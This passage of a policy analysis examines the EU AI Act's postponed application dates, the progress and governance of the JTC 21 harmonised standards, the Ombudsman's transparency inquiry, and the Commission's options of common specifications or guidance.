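The European Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Recital 40 of the final regulation sets the start at 2 December 2027 for listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The new dates cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. They do not depend on the standards, so the rules will apply even if JTC 21 is late again.

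The legislators moved most of the AI rules for machinery into the EU's machinery regulation, where the Commission must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards exist under that regulation, manufacturers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation, but a footnote in the version from the Council of the European Union (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The Official Journal text is dated 8 July. The regulation was published there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for listed uses would have started to apply.

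### Was the postponement justified?

The European Parliament and Council argued mainly that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and authorities in different countries may disagree with its answer. Member states were also late in setting up their authorities and their systems for conformity assessment, so the date might have had to change even if the standards had been ready on time.

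Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that a delay doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the Act regulates too much and its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In this view, the changes are mostly cosmetic and the EU has only gained time.

People affected by these systems have the opposite reason to object, because they must wait longer for protection. The law could have been applied without the standards, since their use is voluntary. The wait can also last well beyond the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be exempt. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to bring such tools to market.

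The cost argument is convincing only if the extra time produces usable standards. In recital 40 the legislators tell the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", but they set no consequence if it fails to do so.

### Where each standard stands

The table compares the status ETUC reported in December 2025 with the latest dated step. "In development" describes the status on 21 October 2026, the date of the European Parliament's update.

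| Standard | Topic | Position in December 2025 | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In Enquiry | Publication 30 July 2026, citation 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft due in mid-December | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft due by early 2026 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft due by early 2026 | In development |
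| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry due on 23 January 2026 | Submission to Enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still within Part 1 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Still within Part 1 | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Enquiry due on 11 February 2026, in one draft with robustness | New German project 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Enquiry due on 11 February 2026, in one draft with accuracy | New German project 4 August 2026 |
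| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Rewrite after the Commission's review | Submission to Enquiry 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Enquiry due by February 2026 | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, international standard | In international ballot | Final draft stage by May 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness have gone backwards on paper, since their joint draft was only about two months from its Enquiry in December 2025.

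The pace of EN 18286 gives a rough timetable for the other standards. The next table allows 12 weeks for the Enquiry, 20 weeks for comments and the Formal Vote, 7 weeks for publication and another 76 days until citation. The last column shows the timetable for any draft that enters its Enquiry on 5 December 2026.

| Step | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Logging (prEN 18229-1) | A draft entering Enquiry now |
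|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opens | 7 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Enquiry closes | 30 July 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| Formal Vote closes | 17 December 2026 | 7 January 2027 | 17 July 2027 |
| Publication | 4 February 2027 | 25 February 2027 | 4 September 2027 |
| Citation | 21 April 2027 | 12 May 2027 | 19 November 2027 |

These dates may be optimistic, because the working group had agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286 before its Enquiry. In June 2026, CEN's catalogue gave forecast publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, about three weeks earlier than in the table, and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard, three months later than in the table.

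The 2025 request, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027. If the logging standard moves at the pace of EN 18286, it will be published three days before then. The catalogue forecasts publication three months after the request expires. If a draft entered its Enquiry now, the Enquiry would close one day before the expiry date. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace M/613 to cover the standards that are late. The Commission replaced M/593 eight months before that request was due to expire.

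2 December 2027 matters more to providers, because the rules for listed uses apply from then. At the pace of EN 18286, a draft has to enter its Enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard before that date. If CEN and CENELEC published the standard straight after the Enquiry, they would save the full 20 weeks, and the draft could enter as late as 7 May 2027. For regulated products, a draft on the normal route can enter its Enquiry as late as 19 August 2027. A company that sells recruitment software should therefore prepare to prove by its own means that it has dealt with bias, because the standard on bias may come too late.

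## Who writes the standards, who checks them and what happens if they fail

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and the public cannot see whom they work for. This matters because, when they decide how a provider must measure bias or when a person must be able to stop a system, they also decide how much protection the AI Act gives in practice. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

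### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, published its own count in January 2025. Of the 143 members it identified, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 per cent, according to Kroet in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Another 23 were academics and 13 came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon together had at least as many members as civil society.

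The Commission has given two different accounts of who the experts are. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025.

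Both figures are uncertain. The Observatory, counting from outside, found 143 experts, but the Commission said more than 200 were registered. If there were exactly 200, the 78 from companies and consultancies would make up 39 per cent, and business would have a majority only if at least 23 of the 57 experts the Observatory missed were also from business. The questionnaire asked the experts themselves, but its results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission reported neither how many experts answered nor how large each group was.

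The results may be compatible, because some "independents" could be consultants, whom the Observatory counted with business. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share in its count falls from 55 to 38 per cent. Companies are probably the largest group, but the evidence does not show that they alone are a majority.

Influence also depends on much more than headcount. For the six delayed drafts covered by the October 2025 package, the make-up of the small drafting group matters more than the make-up of the whole committee. Business is also well represented in the national standards bodies, which vote on the drafts. The Observatory put the corporate share of experts in the national AI committees at 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands.

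### The case for industry and the groups the EU funds

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the resulting standards. Both are fair reasons to include industry experts, but they don't justify keeping the names of those experts' employers from the public.

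To balance industry's influence, the EU pays four organisations to take part in standardisation. The amounts in the table are yearly averages for all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Interests it represents | EU funding | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
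| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

SBS has the most money and the most important post, but it represents businesses, some of which will have to comply with the standards. It may well disagree with Microsoft about costs, yet it is no substitute for a consumer group. Other civil society organisations also take part, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. The Commission acknowledges that the funded groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with uneven participation at national level.

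### Two court rulings

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice explain why the make-up of a private committee became a matter for the Ombudsman. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which began as an Irish dispute over building material, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law although a private body had written it. According to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the ruling requires the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and to confirm that final drafts comply before it cites them.

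In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must have free access to the law and these standards form part of it.

The Commission applies this ruling to a standard only once it is cited, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. On that reading, the duty to disclose covers EN 18286 but not yet any other standard JTC 21 is writing for the request.

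The Commission goes further and argues that there cannot be an overriding public interest in disclosing minutes, agendas and experts' contributions either. But the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process, as the European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

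### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name their clients
- make the minutes and working documents public
- improve the balance of interests in the committee

Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September with 13 questions and a request to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. One of her concerns was that the Commission, in its January 2025 answers, had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

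In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the outcome. But it refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a poor one against requiring members to disclose them, since disclosure would exclude nobody.

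The Commission's position on documents is weaker. It told the Observatory that the responsible department did not receive minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But five officials in its AI Office, which supervises the Act, can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform. The Commission itself wrote in January 2025 that minutes are uploaded there after each meeting. The real obstacles are copyright, data protection, and the CEN and CENELEC rule that working documents stay inside the organisations.

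The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so the Commission has little means of checking what CEN and CENELEC report to it about balanced representation.

By April 2026 the Ombudsman considered the questions about monitoring largely answered and asked for a meeting about transparency. She closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration, according to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She thought that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more.

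The European Ombudsman asked the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to encourage the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions on how to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies.

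The Commission can influence CEN and CENELEC because it pays them grants and decides what each standardisation request says. If it extends or replaces the current request, it could add a duty to publish affiliations and minutes. The duty could also go into the regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to replace the 2012 rules. Two consumer organisations, ANEC and BEUC, had already asked for broader changes to those rules, including principles and limits for harmonised standards, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024).

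### How the Commission checks a standard before citation

The Commission's AI Office checks the standards, with help from the Joint Research Centre. The Commission can hire outside consultants to assess standards, but for the AI Act it decided to rely on its own staff.

Checking begins informally during drafting. Seven officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They explain the law and point out problems but have no vote and do not write the text. The Commission says this helps it catch faults early. When it relied on outside consultants, faults often emerged only after a standard was finished, and the Commission then had to reject the standard or send it back.

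Five of the seven officials belong to the AI Office unit that will help assess the finished standards. They may be reluctant to fail a text that follows their own advice, and their institution badly needs the standards.

For the formal assessment, the officials use the checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed for the outside consultants. Its main criteria ask whether:

- the requirements are consistent with EU law
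- the standard avoids interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably
- the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices
- the tests are reproducible and can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way
- the requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources

The list comes from product safety, and some of its criteria fit AI better than others. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises itself, so it can hardly meet the last criterion as written. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so it must have applied that criterion flexibly. The assessment will be harder for prEN 18228, on risk management, because it lets each provider set its own limits for acceptable risk. The assessors will have to decide whether that choice is justified or arbitrary.

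In February 2025 the Commission did a trial run of the assessment on all the draft harmonised standards. About a dozen officials from several units and the Joint Research Centre commented on the texts, using the same checklist. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Such basic faults, less than three months before the original deadline, suggest that the drafts were far from finished. At least one mismatch between the standards remained in May 2026, when the risk management draft still referred to the logging standard by an outdated title.

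Even a standard that meets every criterion may not guarantee a good result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on processes than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. An AI system could discriminate even if it carries the CE mark, the label that shows compliance with EU product rules.

### Objections by Parliament and member states

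The European Parliament or any member state can formally object to a standard the Commission has cited, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. The objector has to explain why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

Elected politicians can object but cannot veto, because the Commission rules on objections to its own decision. Civil society groups cannot object themselves, so a trade union that believes the bias standard is too weak would have to comment during the Enquiry or persuade a government or Parliament to object. After a restriction or withdrawal, providers would lose the presumption of conformity for the affected clauses.

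### Common specifications and guidance

If the standards fail or do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows this if the fifth condition in the table and one of the first four are met. The Digital Omnibus changed the Act in July 2026, so the exact wording in the consolidated text may differ.

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
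|---|---|
| No standards body accepted the request | Not met, because CEN and CENELEC took on the work |
| The standards did not arrive by the deadline | Met, because none was ready on 31 August 2025 |
| The standards do not address fundamental rights sufficiently | Open until the Commission has assessed them |
| The standards do not comply with the request | Open until the Commission has assessed them |
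| No cited standard covers the requirements, and the Commission expects no citation within a reasonable period | Depends on the topic |

The missed deadline satisfies the first part of the test, so the outcome depends on the last row. The citation of EN 18286 does not settle that part, because the standard mainly serves Article 17, while common specifications for high-risk systems cover only the requirements in Section 2.

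Article 41 does not define a "reasonable period", but a sensible cut-off is 2 December 2027, when the rules for listed uses start to apply. If the cybersecurity and logging standards progress as fast as EN 18286, the Commission can cite them in spring 2027, so it would struggle to argue that no citation is expected by the cut-off. It could make that argument much more easily for the standards on bias, accuracy and robustness, which will probably come too late through the normal process.

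The Commission does not have to act when the conditions are met, and so far it has preferred not to. In April 2025 a spokesperson said it might consider "alternative solutions" if the standards were late (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

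This policy handles bad standards better than missing ones. If the bias standard never arrives, there will be no assessment to make the Commission reconsider. Waiting also leaves less time to prepare common specifications, on which the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum before putting them to a committee of member states. Preparing them would also require many of the same scarce experts who work on the standards.

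Guidance is quicker to produce than common specifications but less useful to a provider. A system that follows common specifications is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, as with a cited standard, but following guidance gives no such presumption. Guidance also doesn't help a manufacturer that needs harmonised standards or common specifications to avoid outside assessment. It does leave providers freer, because Article 41 requires a provider that departs from common specifications to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

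### When a standard is published but not yet cited

A provider may use a standard as soon as CEN and CENELEC publish it, but until the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the provider has to prove that following it satisfies the Act. An authority can accept the standard as evidence of good practice but does not have to treat that evidence as sufficient.

The Commission took 76 days after publication to cite EN 18286, the only standard cited so far. The delay did little harm because the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply, but a similar delay could cause more trouble for a later standard. If CEN and CENELEC published the bias standard on 1 October 2027 and the Commission again took 76 days, it would cite the standard on 16 December, two weeks after the rules for recruitment software begin to apply.

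The recruitment company from the earlier example should adopt the published standard without waiting for the citation. It can list the standard in its compliance strategy as "another standard", one of the routes the draft of EN 18286 allows. For each requirement in Article 10, it should record the clause it followed, the evidence that the method worked and anything the clause leaves out. Annex ZA is a useful starting point, but until the standard is cited, it shows only what CEN and CENELEC believe the standard covers.

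Once the citation appears in the Official Journal, the company should check whether it refers to the edition the company is using and whether the Commission has added a restriction. The company will still need its own evidence for any restricted part.

A gap in the standards would affect providers of biometric systems more. Under Article 43(1) of the Act as adopted in 2024, they may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither is available, they must have a notified body assess their quality management system and technical documentation, however good their own evidence is.
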